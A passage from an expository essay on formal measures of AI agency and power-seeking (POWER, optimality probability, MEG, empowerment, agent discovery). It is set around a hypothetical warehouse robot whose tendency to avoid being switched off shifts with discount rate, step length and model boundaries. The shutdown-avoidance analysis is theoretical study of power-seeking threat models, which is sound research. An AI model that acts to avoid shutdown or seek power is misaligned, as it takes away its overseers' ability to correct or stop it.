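Duplicate actions also affect this comparison. In a simplified case, the only goal is to be on the left, the device has a single context, and a mouse goes left 20 times. If the only actions are "left" and "right", both explanations give this behaviour a probability of 1/21, so the mouse is equally likely to be an agent or a device. If "left" is split into the three gaits and the mouse trots every time, the odds become about 40 million to one in favour of a device. This is because the agent explanation spreads its prediction evenly over the gaits, which divides its probability by 3 at each step, while the device explanation soon gives trotting a high probability. If the mouse instead walks seven times, trots seven times and hops six times, the odds are about three to one in favour of an agent.

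MEG gives the two mice the same score because it doesn't depend on how they choose among equally good actions. Under Orseau and colleagues' method, a fixed habit in a detail that doesn't matter to the goal is strong evidence against agency, but only if the analyst has listed that detail.

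## Time horizon and step length

Changing how far ahead a robot plans can reverse an analyst's conclusions about it, even when the states, the actions and the distribution over goals stay the same. Suppose the warehouse robot has four moves at the end of a shift. Three lead to storage rooms, where a worker switches it off for good. The fourth leads to a gateway, from which it can take any of ten permanent jobs. Each state's reward is again drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

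Dividing each option's value by γ/(1 − γ) turns it into an average per step, as in POWER. A storage room is then worth its own reward, and going to the gateway is worth

(1 − γ) × g + γ × M,

where g is the reward at the gateway and M is the highest of the ten job rewards. The gateway is optimal when this sum exceeds the rewards of all three storage rooms, which has a probability equal to the average of the sum's cube.

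| Discount rate | Probability that the gateway is optimal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 0.68 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 67% |
| approaching 1 | 10/13, or 77% |

At γ = 0 the robot compares only the four states it can reach next, each equally likely to have the highest reward, so it usually does best by going where it will be switched off. Near γ = 1 it compares thirteen final states, ten of which are behind the gateway, so it usually does best by staying on. POWER is 10/11 at the gateway and 1/2 in a storage room at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1, so the gateway gives the robot more power even when γ is too low for most goals to favour going there.

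For a single goal, lengthening the horizon can reverse the choice twice. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small fork where the left branch is best when the discount rate γ is very low or very high, and the right branch is best in between. The same thing happens if the left branch gives a reward of 1 immediately and 5 two steps later, while the right branch gives a reward of 5 after one step. The left branch is better when 1 − 5γ + 5γ² is positive, which is true when γ is below about 0.28 or above about 0.72.

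A longer horizon can also make an agent more careful. Suppose a robot can deliver one box per shift by driving slowly. If it drives fast, it has a 1/2 chance of delivering three boxes and a 1/2 chance of breaking down permanently before delivering any. With one shift left, driving fast is better, because it delivers 1.5 boxes on average. With two shifts left, the robot should drive slowly first and then fast, which delivers 2.5 boxes on average, compared with 2.25 if it drives fast in both. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) finds a similar shift from risk-seeking behaviour at short horizons to risk-neutral or risk-averse behaviour at long ones. It warns of misalignment when an agent's horizon is shorter than the one people care about, either because the agent can't optimise over a longer one or because they programmed it with a shorter one.

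### Which results hold at every discount rate

Theorem 6.13 compares sets of final outcomes and covers only agents that maximise average reward. Turner and colleagues also prove two results that hold for every discount rate but require a stricter symmetry. These results compare whole routes, using how often a policy visits each state and how much weight the discount gives each visit.

Under Proposition 6.6, if the routes from one state contain a copy of the routes from another, the first state has at least as much POWER for most reward distributions. The copy can leave out any route that is never the single best one. Under Proposition 6.9, which compares two actions in a similar way, the action with more routes tends to seek more POWER and to be optimal. The claim about optimality also requires that the agent have no other way of reaching the states that the two actions lead to.

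Anna's fork doesn't meet the condition of Proposition 6.9, because OFF is one step from the start while the jobs are two steps away, and no swap of states can turn a one-step route into a two-step route. This difference can change which action most reward arrangements favour. If the six states have rewards of −1, −10, −100 and so on down to −100,000, in any order, and γ is 1/2, "right" is better when the average of the corridor's reward and the best job's reward is higher than the reward at OFF. Each penalty is ten times the last, so the larger penalty largely determines the average, and "right" is better only if OFF has a worse penalty than both the corridor and the best job. This happens in 324 of the 720 arrangements, so most of this orbit favours shutdown. With γ close enough to 1, 540 arrangements favour "right", as before.

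The analyst can restore the symmetry by modelling the ramp as a state between the start and OFF. Swapping the ramp with the corridor, and OFF with A, then turns the route to OFF into a route to A. Proposition 6.9 now applies, so at every discount rate, at least as many members of each orbit favour "right" as favour "down". Whether the robot tends to avoid shutdown at γ = 1/2 can therefore depend on whether the model includes the ramp.

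Turner and colleagues describe the symmetries in these two propositions as "hard-to-satisfy". Theorem 6.13 applies to many more environments because average reward doesn't depend on what happens along the way. They also prove that POWER changes continuously as γ approaches 1, so a strict advantage in POWER at γ = 1 also holds at discount rates close enough to 1. They leave the corresponding link for optimality probability to future work. How close γ must be to 1 depends on the model. At γ = 0.9, a job has a weight of 0.9 if the robot passes through one other state to reach it, but only 0.12 if it passes through twenty.

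### When power is a detour

Even with γ near 1, most goals may favour the action that leads to less POWER. A row of three rooms, X, Y and Z, gives the same numbers as Turner and colleagues' detour example, mentioned earlier. One-way doors lead from X to Y and from Y to Z, and the robot can stay in any room indefinitely. From its starting point, it can enter X or Y.

A robot in X can end up in the best of three rooms, so its POWER is 3/4 in the limit. From Y it can reach only two rooms, so its POWER there is 2/3. But entering X is optimal only if X is the best room, and the probability of that is 1/3. If Y or Z is better, going through X just delays the robot by one step.

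The two measures disagree because the delay is frequent but reduces total reward by less than one unit, whereas missing X when X is the best room reduces reward at every later step. Turner and colleagues explain that POWER depends on the mean of optimal value, while optimality probability is more like a median.

The result also depends on whether the analyst lets γ approach 1 or uses average reward. At any γ just below 1, entering X is suboptimal for most reward functions because it takes an extra step. A single step's delay has no effect on a long-run average, so for an agent that maximises average reward, entering X is optimal under *every* reward function, while entering Y is still optimal for only two thirds of them.

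### Days and hours

A discount factor applies per step, so its effect depends on how long a step lasts. With a discount factor of 0.9 per day, a reward loses half its weight in about 6.6 days. To describe the same preferences in hours, the analyst must use the 24th root of 0.9, which is about 0.9956. If the analyst switches to hours but keeps 0.9, the daily factor becomes 0.9²⁴, or about 0.08, and a reward loses half its weight in about 6.6 hours.

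*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) interprets the discount as a random stopping time. After each step, the process stops with probability 1 − γ, and only the agent's state at that moment counts. A discount of 0.9 per day gives the process a 10% chance of stopping each day, while 0.9 per hour gives it a 92% chance of stopping within the first day.

Suppose passing through the gateway takes a day. With a discount of 0.9 per day, the gateway is optimal with probability 67%. If the analyst switches to hours, converts the discount, and gives the robot the same gateway reward in each of the 24 hours, the probability is still 67%. If the analyst forgets to convert the discount and leaves it at 0.9 per hour, the probability falls to 26%.

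POWER can change even after a correct conversion, because its definition excludes the reward for the first step. With daily steps, the definition excludes the robot's whole day at the gateway, and POWER there is 0.91. With hourly steps, it excludes only the first hour, so the other 23 hours count and POWER falls to 0.87. The gateway still ranks far above the storage rooms, but POWER values from models with different step lengths are not directly comparable.

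An analyst who forgets to convert the discount misjudges the robot without changing it, but engineers who make the same mistake in training can change the robot itself. If they upgrade a robot from one decision a day to one an hour and retrain it with γ still at 0.9, they train it to plan for hours instead of days. Shorter steps may also give the robot new options, such as turning back halfway through the gateway. Either change to the robot may make a different verdict correct.

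### Longer episodes and nearer goals

The definition of maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) includes no discount rate, but the score depends on the number of decisions. MacDermott and colleagues prove that the maximum score is the sum, over all decisions, of the logarithm of the number of available actions. This maximum is 0.69 for one choice between two actions and 6.93 for ten such choices. A longer episode offers more opportunity to see evidence of a goal. The mouse that finds the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19 in one trial and 1.93 in ten, which is higher than the 0.69 that a perfect mouse scores in one trial.

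Dividing the total by the number of decisions doesn't remove the dependence on step length. Suppose an analyst records a perfect mouse's single move as ten decisions. If the mouse has to step the right way all ten times to reach the cheese, the total rises from 0.69 to 6.93 and the average stays at 0.69. If only the first step matters, because the mouse then slides the rest of the way, the cheese hypothesis doesn't help predict the other nine decisions, so the total stays at 0.69 and the average falls to 0.069.

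Detecting a distant goal doesn't always require long observation. MacDermott and colleagues' theorem on pseudo-terminal goals, used earlier to substitute tonight's final state for next year's profit, implies that a system must score at least as high for a goal about tomorrow as for one about next week. This holds only if the nearer variables are the only link between the system's decisions and the distant variable.

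This condition fails if the score covers decisions the robot will make on Wednesday, because Tuesday's state can't block their effect on Friday. It also fails if the description of Tuesday leaves out too much. Suppose a truck will arrive on Friday at one of two docks, each equally likely, and the robot knows on Monday which one. The robot goes to that dock by Tuesday and waits. Its position on Tuesday is then a poor target for the same reason as the mouse's final position, so the target has to include the truck's dock as well.

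MacDermott and colleagues note that goals that are only a means to an end often look like this, because an agent may want different intermediate results in different circumstances. Where the condition holds, a score of 0 for tomorrow rules out a positive score for next week, but a high score for tomorrow doesn't show that the system has a goal for next week. MEG can therefore detect a long-term goal from short-term behaviour, but it doesn't show how long-term the goal is. In the gateway example, the length of the time horizon determined whether the robot tended to avoid shutdown.

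### Empowerment

Empowerment, which appeared earlier as another way of counting options, measures an agent's control without using rewards. It treats the world as a communication channel, with the agent's actions as the input and its later sensor readings as the output. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, define it as the capacity of this channel:

empowerment = max over ways of choosing actions of [H(S) − H(S | A)].

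Here A is the action sequence, S is the later sensor reading, and H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The difference is how much knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the reading. In the n-step version, the agent picks all n actions in advance, and S is the reading after the last one. In a deterministic world, this value is the logarithm of the number of readings the agent can reach.

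The analyst chooses the time horizon n, and this choice can reverse the ranking of two states by empowerment. Suppose one hallway opens onto four rooms, and the robot can stay in any of them. Another hallway splits into two corridors, each with five such rooms. For n = 1, empowerment is 2 bits in the first hallway and 1 bit in the second. For n = 2, it is still 2 bits in the first but 3.3 bits in the second.

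At long horizons, the differences can disappear. On an empty 10 × 10 grid where the robot can move one square or stay put at each step, it can reach these numbers of squares:

| Number of steps | From a corner | From a central square |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 21 | 59 |
| 18 | 100 | 100 |

With 18 steps, empowerment is 6.6 bits everywhere, so it no longer favours the centre. *Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) describes this flattening and proposes adding up empowerment over many horizons, with less weight on longer ones. Someone still has to choose how fast the weights fall, although the paper presents the method as a way to avoid choosing a horizon.

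Empowerment sometimes doesn't converge as n increases. If the robot can visit either of two side rooms but must come straight back each time, its empowerment is 1 bit when n is odd and 0 bits when n is even. Turner and colleagues use an example with this odd-even pattern to criticise empowerment, and *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026) constructs another in which increasing n only shifts the phase of the alternation. POWER in the two-room case approaches 7/12 as γ approaches 1.

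A short horizon can also miss control that depends on a combination of actions. In an example from *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an agent presses one of two buttons, then presses one again. The final reading is 1 if the presses differ and 0 if they match. The first press changes nothing visible, so one-step empowerment is 0. If the first press is random and the agent doesn't remember it, knowing the second press doesn't help predict the final reading either. But two-step empowerment is 1 bit.

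When n is greater than 1, the analyst also has to decide whether the agent can react to what happens between steps. Suppose a light turns red or green at random after the first step, and the button that opens door A under red opens door B under green. If the agent has to choose its buttons in advance, it can't control which door opens, so its empowerment is 0 bits. If it can see the light before choosing, its empowerment is 1 bit. Salge and colleagues expected such feedback to make little difference in most scenarios. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) allows feedback and reports the result in bits per window of time, not per step.

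In practice, the available computing power often limits n. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) notes that each extra step multiplies the number of action sequences by the number of actions. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022) uses five steps in a four-room grid, enough for the agent to see into other rooms while keeping the calculation manageable. With nine actions per step, five steps give 59,049 sequences. These are sensible reasons for choosing n, but they have little to do with how far ahead the agent plans. *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) at least makes the dependence explicit by writing the horizon and the observed output as arguments of empowerment.

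Ji and colleagues replace the fixed n with a discount rate, using the random stopping time described above. They also let the agent choose among reactive policies instead of fixed action sequences. Empowerment still depends on the horizon. In a grid of two rooms joined by a door, empowerment at γ = 0.5 is high both at the door and in the middle of each room. At γ = 0.95, it is high around the door.

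Matching the horizons doesn't make empowerment agree with POWER, because the two measures also weight reliability differently. Suppose one state lets the robot choose either of two final rooms and always reach it. Another lets it aim for any of three rooms, but it reaches the chosen one only 85% of the time and otherwise ends up in one of the other two at random. With a horizon long enough for the robot to arrive, empowerment is 1 bit in the first state and about 0.82 bits in the second. With uniform IID reward and γ near 1, POWER is 0.67 in the first and 0.69 in the second. Ji and colleagues show a similar reversal, in which the state with two reliable outcomes has higher empowerment but the state with three less reliable ones lets an agent adapt better to a randomly drawn reward.

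## Where the agent ends and at what level it is described

Most of the examples so far have taken the robot's boundary for granted. But a robot consists of a planner, a camera, image software, wheels and a battery, and an analyst could treat most of these as part of the planner's surroundings. Abel and colleagues argue that drawing this boundary is one of several choices an analyst must make before judging whether any system has agency. Together, these choices form a reference frame.

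### The four conditions

Abel and colleagues start from a definition that the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and two co-authors published in 2009. It sets conditions that a system must meet to have agency, and each condition requires a choice. A thermostat shows how the choices can go either way:

| Condition | What the observer must choose | Two ways to see a thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| it is a distinct individual | a boundary | the thermostat alone, or with its heater |
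| it is the source of its own actions | which causal variables to consider | its sensor trips the switch, or the room's temperature does |
| it has a goal | what counts as pursuing a goal | it wants a 20° room, or it merely opens and closes a circuit |
| it adapts | which changes count as adaptation | switching on and off counts, or only a new switching rule does |

The claims that agency depends on how a system is described rest mostly on examples. Someone holding a stick may use it as an extension of her arm or treat it as a separate object. A wall that collapses when a wrecking ball hits it could count as the source of its own fall, though most people would blame the ball and its operator. A reward function that gives 0 to everything fits any behaviour, because every action is then optimal. A fixed rule from inputs to outputs is adaptive if any change of output counts as adaptation, but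 not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues describe this as a purely philosophical argument. They leave to future work both a formal definition of a reference frame and a proof that agency depends on one.

The argument shows that each condition for agency, taken separately, can hold in one frame and fail in another. This doesn't prove that the verdict on agency changes with the frame, because agency requires all the conditions at once, and the verdict can stay the same while individual conditions vary. For example, a boundary wide enough to include whatever set a rock rolling also includes most of what the rock could adapt to, so the rock may fail at least one condition in every frame. Likewise, a person may count as an agent in every frame that anyone would seriously use. We may therefore need a frame to reach a verdict, yet reach the same verdict in every frame. To find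 out whether the verdict changes, we have to look at particular systems and particular choices of frame.

### Moving the boundary

Abel and colleagues rely on Jiang for their claim about boundaries. Jiang lists quantities in reinforcement learning that change when part of a system moves from the agent to the environment. One is the Bellman error, which measures how inconsistent a proposed set of values is with the rewards and the values of the states that follow.

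In his smallest example, a learner faces one of two situations with equal probability, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0. The learner's software can't tell them apart, and it predicts 0.5 in both. If the two situations count as different states, each prediction is off by 0.5, so the mean squared error is 0.25. If the software counts as part of the environment, there is only one state with a random reward, and 0.5 is exactly its expected value, so the error is 0 even though the learner does the same thing.

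The optimal policy can change too. Suppose a truck is equally likely to stop at the east dock or the west dock, and a robot gets a reward of 1 if it goes to the dock where the truck stops. Beforehand, the robot can radio the driver, which raises the probability of the east dock to 90%. The robot's camera can see the truck, but its software shrinks the image so much that the truck is no longer visible when the image reaches the planner.

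If the software is part of the agent, the states are full images. The optimal policy goes to the truck and always earns 1, so radioing the driver makes no difference. If the software is part of the environment, the best policy is to radio the driver and then go east, which earns 0.9 on average, compared with 0.5 without the call. An analyst will therefore conclude that the robot has a reason to influence the driver only if the software is treated as part of the environment. Jiang uses a similar construction to show that demonstrations of optimal behaviour under one boundary can be useless to a learner with a narrower view.

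The boundary determines which information the best policy can use, so what counts as optimal depends on where the boundary is drawn. Optimality probability and POWER both rely on optimal policies, so they also depend on the boundary. The reward a particular policy earns does not. A robot that radios the driver and goes east averages 0.9 under both descriptions, which anyone can check by watching it.

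Abel and colleagues also mention that the random number generator could go on either side of the boundary. In Jiang's paper, this generator belongs to the simulator that runs the environment. If the state includes the generator's internal state, it determines every future coin toss, and the optimal policy is that of an agent who knows all the outcomes in advance.

This changes one of the earlier warehouse results. When a dispatcher assigned one of five bays at random, shutdown was optimal with probability 15%, because "down" was worth the average of five rewards. If the dispatcher uses a computer's random number generator and the analyst includes the generator's internal state in the description, "down" leads to one particular bay, and the probability rises to 25%. But the robot couldn't act on this information, because it can't read the generator.

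Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's Proposition 10 for the claim that these quantities depend on the boundary, but that proposition establishes that no finite sample can reliably show whether a given set of candidate functions contains the true values. Jiang's examples and the discussion around them support the claim instead.

### Which variables reveal an agent

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) looks for agents by experiment. Roughly, it counts something as an agent if it would choose a different policy after learning that its actions had different effects. For example, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change if the pipe were wider. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) bases its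 definition of "functional agency" on this idea.

In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and on the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3.

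The model has three variables: the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable has a *mechanism*, the rule that determines it from the variables before it. The mechanism for the choice is the mouse's policy, and the mechanism for the position is how slippery the ice is. An experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, gives the mouse time to learn about the change, and checks whether its policy responds. The mouse starts choosing left if the cheese moves to the left with probability 0.9, or if the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

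To find out what the mouse cares about for its own sake, the experimenter cuts links:

- Suppose getting the cheese no longer depends on the mouse's position. The mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, so position mattered only as a means to the cheese.
- Suppose the mouse's choice no longer affects its position. The mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, so it was responding for the sake of what its choice could bring about.

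If one variable's mechanism responds to another's in this purposeful way, the algorithm labels the first variable a decision and the second a utility. Here the choice is the decision and getting the cheese is the utility.

These labels depend on which variables the model includes. If the model omits the cheese, the algorithm still finds an agent, but position looks like the goal because it affects nothing else in the model.

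Omitting a variable can also make the agent disappear. Remove the ice, let the mouse see the cheese, and use these three variables:

```
cheese's location ---> mouse's move ---> meal
        |                                 ^
        +---------------------------------+
```

The mouse gets a meal if it moves to where the cheese is. If the experimenter installs a device that feeds the mouse only when it goes the other way, the mouse learns to do so, and the algorithm labels the move a decision and the meal a utility. If the meal is left out of the model, all that remains is an arrow from the cheese's location to the mouse's move. The move then has no effects in the model, so no experiment on the remaining variables can show that the mouse moves for the sake of an effect. The algorithm finds no agent, although nothing about the mouse has changed. Kenton and colleagues therefore require the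 model to include either the utility or some variable on the way to it.

Whether a system counts as an agent also depends on how far back in time the model goes. Suppose someone replaces a heater with a cooler. An installed thermostat won't adapt, so by itself it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the cooler, they would have built it differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. By the same reasoning, Kenton and colleagues count a reinforcement learning policy together with its training process as an agent, but generally not the fixed policy by itself.

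Even so, the algorithm doesn't allow every description. One common learning system has a "critic" that predicts the reward from each action and an "actor" that uses those predictions to choose actions. With detailed variables, the algorithm finds two agents: an actor whose goal is high ratings from the critic, and a critic whose goal is accurate predictions. With only the action, the resulting state and the reward, it finds a single agent whose goal is reward. Kenton and colleagues accept both descriptions. They reject a diagram that treats the critic as an agent and the actor as a passive mechanism, because the actor's policy responds to changes in the critic. That diagram would also have led a safety analyst to conclude that the system isn't trying to influence its surroundings.

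The method doesn't work well when two agents have the same goal. If a human and a robot share a utility, it assigns all the decisions to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this a mistake and hope to fix it. Two things can share a goal and still be separate agents, so the boundary found through the experiments isn't always where people would put it.

### Choosing a level of description

We can predict a robot from the currents in its motors, from what its software does, or from the assumption that it wants to deliver boxes. Dennett called these the physical, design and intentional stances. Abel and colleagues suggest that his ideas might help us choose a frame on principle, by picking the one that predicts or explains best.

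*Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) makes this idea more precise. According to Geometry Matters' summary, data contains a real pattern if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, even if nobody has found that description yet. The page illustrates this with six noisy images of a checkerboard, each 65 KB before compression. The cleanest compresses to 1 KB, noisier ones to between 19 and 58 KB, and the noisiest doesn't compress at all. A pattern can therefore be present to a greater or lesser degree.

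The same test works for goals. Suppose a robot makes 100 choices between two docks, and the hypothesis that it wants to meet the truck predicts 90 of them correctly. Listing the choices directly takes 100 bits. The alternative is to state the goal and then list the exceptions. With an error rate of 10%, an efficient code needs on average

−(0.9 × log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 × log₂ 0.1) = 0.47 bits per choice,

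or about 47 bits for all 100. (Stating the error rate adds a few bits, which we can ignore.) If stating the goal takes 20 bits, the total is 67, and the goal description wins. If it takes 60 bits, the total is 107, and it loses. As with simplicity weights, the cost of stating a goal depends on the description language, so two analysts could disagree about which case they are in.

More data makes this disagreement less important. Each choice saves about 0.53 bits compared with a direct listing, so a goal that costs 20 bits pays for itself after 38 choices and one that costs 60 bits after 113. But beating a direct listing isn't the same as being the best description. Suppose a list of the robot's habits costs 50 bits and predicts 95% of its choices, and a complete physical account costs 10,000 bits and predicts all of them:

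| Description | Bits for 100 choices | Bits for 1,000 | Bits for 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct listing | 100 | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| goal (20 bits, 90% right) | 67 | 489 | 46,920 |
| habits (50 bits, 95% right) | 79 | 336 | 28,690 |
| physics (10,000 bits, all right) | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

The shortest description uses the goal for 100 choices, habits for 1,000 choices, and physics for 100,000 choices. Predictive gain can therefore be used to select a level only after someone has decided how long to watch. The level selected also depends on what the observer already knows. Someone who already has a complete physical account for other reasons doesn't have to count its length again, and can use it to predict every choice from the start.

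The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar objection, about an extraterrestrial that could calculate every physical cause. *Dennett y el realismo fisicista* reports Dennett's answer that an observer who doesn't adopt the higher-level perspective fails to notice something real. This makes sense under his criterion, since descriptions based on the goal, the habits and the physics are all shorter than a direct listing of 100,000 choices, and more than one pattern can be real. But then the criterion doesn't choose between levels either. It can reject a description that adds more length than it saves, and several others usually remain.

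The data also has to be the same for every description. A goal that predicts which dock the robot visits may predict nothing about its motor currents, so an analyst who records only the currents could conclude that the goal has no predictive value. The Bactra Review's *Brainchildren*, a review of Dennett's book of that name, describes a technique for building the smallest model that predicts as well as any pattern based solely on a signal can. The technique determines how much detail to keep, but the analyst must still choose the signal.

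Compression also works poorly on short records. A single choice between two docks takes one bit to list, so a goal that takes more than one bit to state cannot shorten the description. Kenton and colleagues make this criticism of Orseau and colleagues' comparison of agents with devices, and add that the comparison uses only what a system actually does. Kenton and colleagues' own method can detect an agent that makes one simple choice, if an experimenter can change the consequences and let the agent adapt.

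*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) takes a physical system and a decision problem in which some facts are hidden, and checks whether the system's dynamics are consistent with holding beliefs about those facts and acting optimally on them. This test does not compare predictions, so a system can pass even when a physical description predicts it better. However, the analyst has to supply the decision problem, and the robot that goes to the wrong dock 10% of the time would fail unless its beliefs could account for the mistakes.

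### Relative or arbitrary

Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, object that frame-dependence makes agency "a property of perspective rather than of the system itself". On that view, they say, it could no longer be an objective feature of a system. They would rather look at how a system processes information, and they distinguish three classes:

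- Class I systems react to their current input and have no memory.
- Class II systems have memory but follow a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change their own rule as a result of their past activity.

They propose that only Class III systems can have agency, though belonging to that class isn't sufficient.

But these classes also depend on a frame. For example, a thermostat might turn its heater on below 18°, turn it off above 20°, and leave it as it is in between. If the boundary encloses both the thermostat and the heater, the system needs memory, because its output at 19° depends on what happened earlier. If the heater is outside and its status is one of the thermostat's inputs, the thermostat needs no memory. Kagan and colleagues put "on/off" thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, though engineers use both terms for a thermostat that switches its heater fully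 on or fully off.

Whether a system belongs to Class II or Class III can also depend on how it is described. Suppose a thermostat raises its switching temperatures by half a degree whenever someone overrides it. If we treat those temperatures as part of its rule, the rule changes with experience, which suggests Class III. We could instead treat them as numbers in its memory, in which case one fixed rule covers everything it does, which suggests Class II. Kagan and colleagues could reasonably reply that rules change slowly and memories change quickly, but the class would then depend on a time scale.

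*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises a different problem. If a system needs an outside agent to draw its boundary, then that agent needs another to draw its own, and so on forever. This seems less serious, because drawing a boundary just means specifying which variables go on which side. A short computer program could run the calculation for every possible boundary, and nobody would first have to establish that the program was an agent.

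A better reply to Kagan and colleagues is that a relative quantity need not be arbitrary. If a train moves at 30 metres per second and a passenger walks forward on it at 1 metre per second, her velocity is 1 metre per second relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Once we choose a frame, measurement determines the answer, and anyone can convert it to the other frame by adding or subtracting the train's velocity.

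Agency measures share the first of these features. Kenton and colleagues prove that, for a given set of variables, their experiments recover the correct decisions and utilities. The proof assumes, among other things, that agents always choose optimally and that experimenters can set every mechanism as they like. When the assumptions hold, two analysts who use the same variables will identify the same agents.

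Some conversion rules exist too:

| Change of frame | Conversion | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| splitting a state | give each new state the old one's reward | optimality probability and POWER |
| splitting an action in MEG | divide the old baseline probability among the new actions | the perfect mouse's score |
| moving image software across the boundary | none needed | what a given policy earns |

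But most of these rules convert less than the rule for velocity does. An analyst can go from the train's frame to the ground's and back without losing anything. An analyst who merges sorting, packing and patrolling into "still running" can't recover Anna's probability of 3/4 from the merged model, and one who has only the model without the meal can't work out that the mouse wants cheese. Kenton and colleagues work through one example of removing variables from a model with mechanisms and leave a general treatment of game diagrams to future work.

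Conversion also can't settle every disagreement. Even after Anna has carried her rewards over to Ben's list of states, the two still disagree if Ben thinks robots' goals distinguish between bays, and only evidence about robots could resolve that. Conversion rules are useful because they separate differences in description from differences in belief.

Abel and colleagues show that a verdict about agency requires a choice of frame. They call that choice arbitrary, but their argument doesn't establish that every frame is equally good. They also ask which principles for choosing a frame are defensible, a question that would have little point if any frame would do. Kenton and colleagues rule out some frames by requiring variables that people can measure and change.

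The purpose of an analysis can narrow the choice further. Someone who wants to predict what the robot at the docks will do should treat its image software as part of the environment, because the planner can't act on what the software removes. Someone deciding whether to replace the software should treat it as part of the agent. That description shows that a better image could raise the robot's average reward from 0.9 to 1 and would remove its reason to radio the driver.

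## Whether a neural network supplies its own representation

An analyst's purpose can narrow the choice of representation, but a trained neural network might narrow it further. To choose an action, the network turns its inputs into activations, internal numbers that preserve some distinctions between inputs and lose others. If the warehouse robot's network responds to all five bays in the same way, that seems to be a reason to use Anna's list of states rather than Ben's, whatever either of them prefers.

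MacDermott and colleagues hope to apply maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) in this way. They suggest scoring a network against utility functions of its hidden states, which are the activations between its input and output. An analyst wouldn't have to guess whether the robot's goal concerns bays or being off, because the search would cover anything the network encodes.

Without a limit on the utility functions, this search will always succeed. Suppose the robot's hidden state after a move records both the move and the camera image that preceded it. (Language models are similar because they read their own earlier output.) The search then includes utility functions like Shah's, which reward a policy for doing what it does, so every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. The analyst therefore has to restrict the utility functions, for example to simple formulas in the activations,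 but which formulas are simple depends on how the network arranges its activations.

### Different weights, same behaviour

Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output. The hidden unit multiplies x by a weight a and replaces any negative result with 0, an operation known as a ReLU. The output multiplies the result by a second weight b:

output = b × max(0, a × x).

If the weights a and b are both 1, an input of 3 gives an activation of 3 and an output of 3. If a is 10 and b is 0.1, the same input gives an activation of 30, but the output is still 3. The two networks give the same output for every input, because multiplying a number by a positive constant before a ReLU has the same effect as multiplying it afterwards. Yet an analyst who says that a network "strongly represents" x when the activation exceeds 10 will say so of the second network, but not the first, when the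 input is 3.

Multiplying a utility function by 10 doesn't change its MEG score, but rescaling one of two hidden units can. Suppose one unit's activation is the number of boxes the robot has handled, the other's is the distance it has driven in kilometres, and the utility is their sum. The robot can switch off (no boxes, no distance), sort (two boxes) or patrol (three kilometres), and it always patrols. Patrolling has the highest sum, so MEG is ln 3, or 1.10. If the box unit's input weights are multiplied by 10 and its output weights are divided by 10, the robot still always patrols, but the sums become 0 for switching off, 20 for sorting and 3 for patrolling, and MEG falls to 0.17.

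Two other changes can leave a network's behaviour intact. We can reorder the units in a layer, as long as each keeps its own weights. A layer of 16 units has about 2 × 10¹³ orderings, so it means little that "unit 7" encodes the battery charge. We can also mix units together where the network doesn't apply a ReLU or similar function to each one. If the activations are x and y and the output is x + 2y, we can store (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2 instead, and give them output weights of 3/√2 and −1/√2. The output is the same, but neither unit now encodes x or y alone. In transformers, which include most current language models, every layer reads from and writes to a shared vector called the residual stream. We could rotate this vector and adjust the surrounding weights to compensate.

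Some restrictions on utility functions are immune to these changes:

| Utility functions allowed | Reordering units | Rescaling a unit | Mixing units |
|---|---|---|---|
| the sum of all activations | same score | score can change | score can change |
| the activation of any one unit | same score | same score | score can change |
| any weighted sum of activations | same score | same score | same score |

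Weighted sums are the safest choice because the weights can compensate for all three changes, but they can fit too much. With a layer of 1,000 units, the activations for 1,000 outcomes can differ enough that any assignment of utilities to those outcomes matches some weighted sum. For a small warehouse, allowing only weighted sums therefore doesn't restrict the utility function.

### Matching an algorithm to a network

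In causal abstraction, researchers propose an algorithm and test whether the network implements it, instead of interpreting activations directly. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a network that receives two pairs of items and answers "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One candidate algorithm checks whether the left pair matches, then whether the right pair matches, and then compares the two results.

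To test this algorithm, a researcher needs an alignment map, a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into another list of numbers. Some of these numbers are supposed to encode the left result and others the right result. The test then goes as follows:

- Run the network on A, A, B, C. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no".
- Run it on A, B, C, C, where the left pair doesn't match, and copy the numbers for the left result.
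- Paste them into the first run, convert the list back into activations, and let the network finish.

Changing the algorithm's left result to "no match" means that neither pair matches, so its answer becomes "yes". If the network also switches to "yes", it passes. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network and the algorithm agree.

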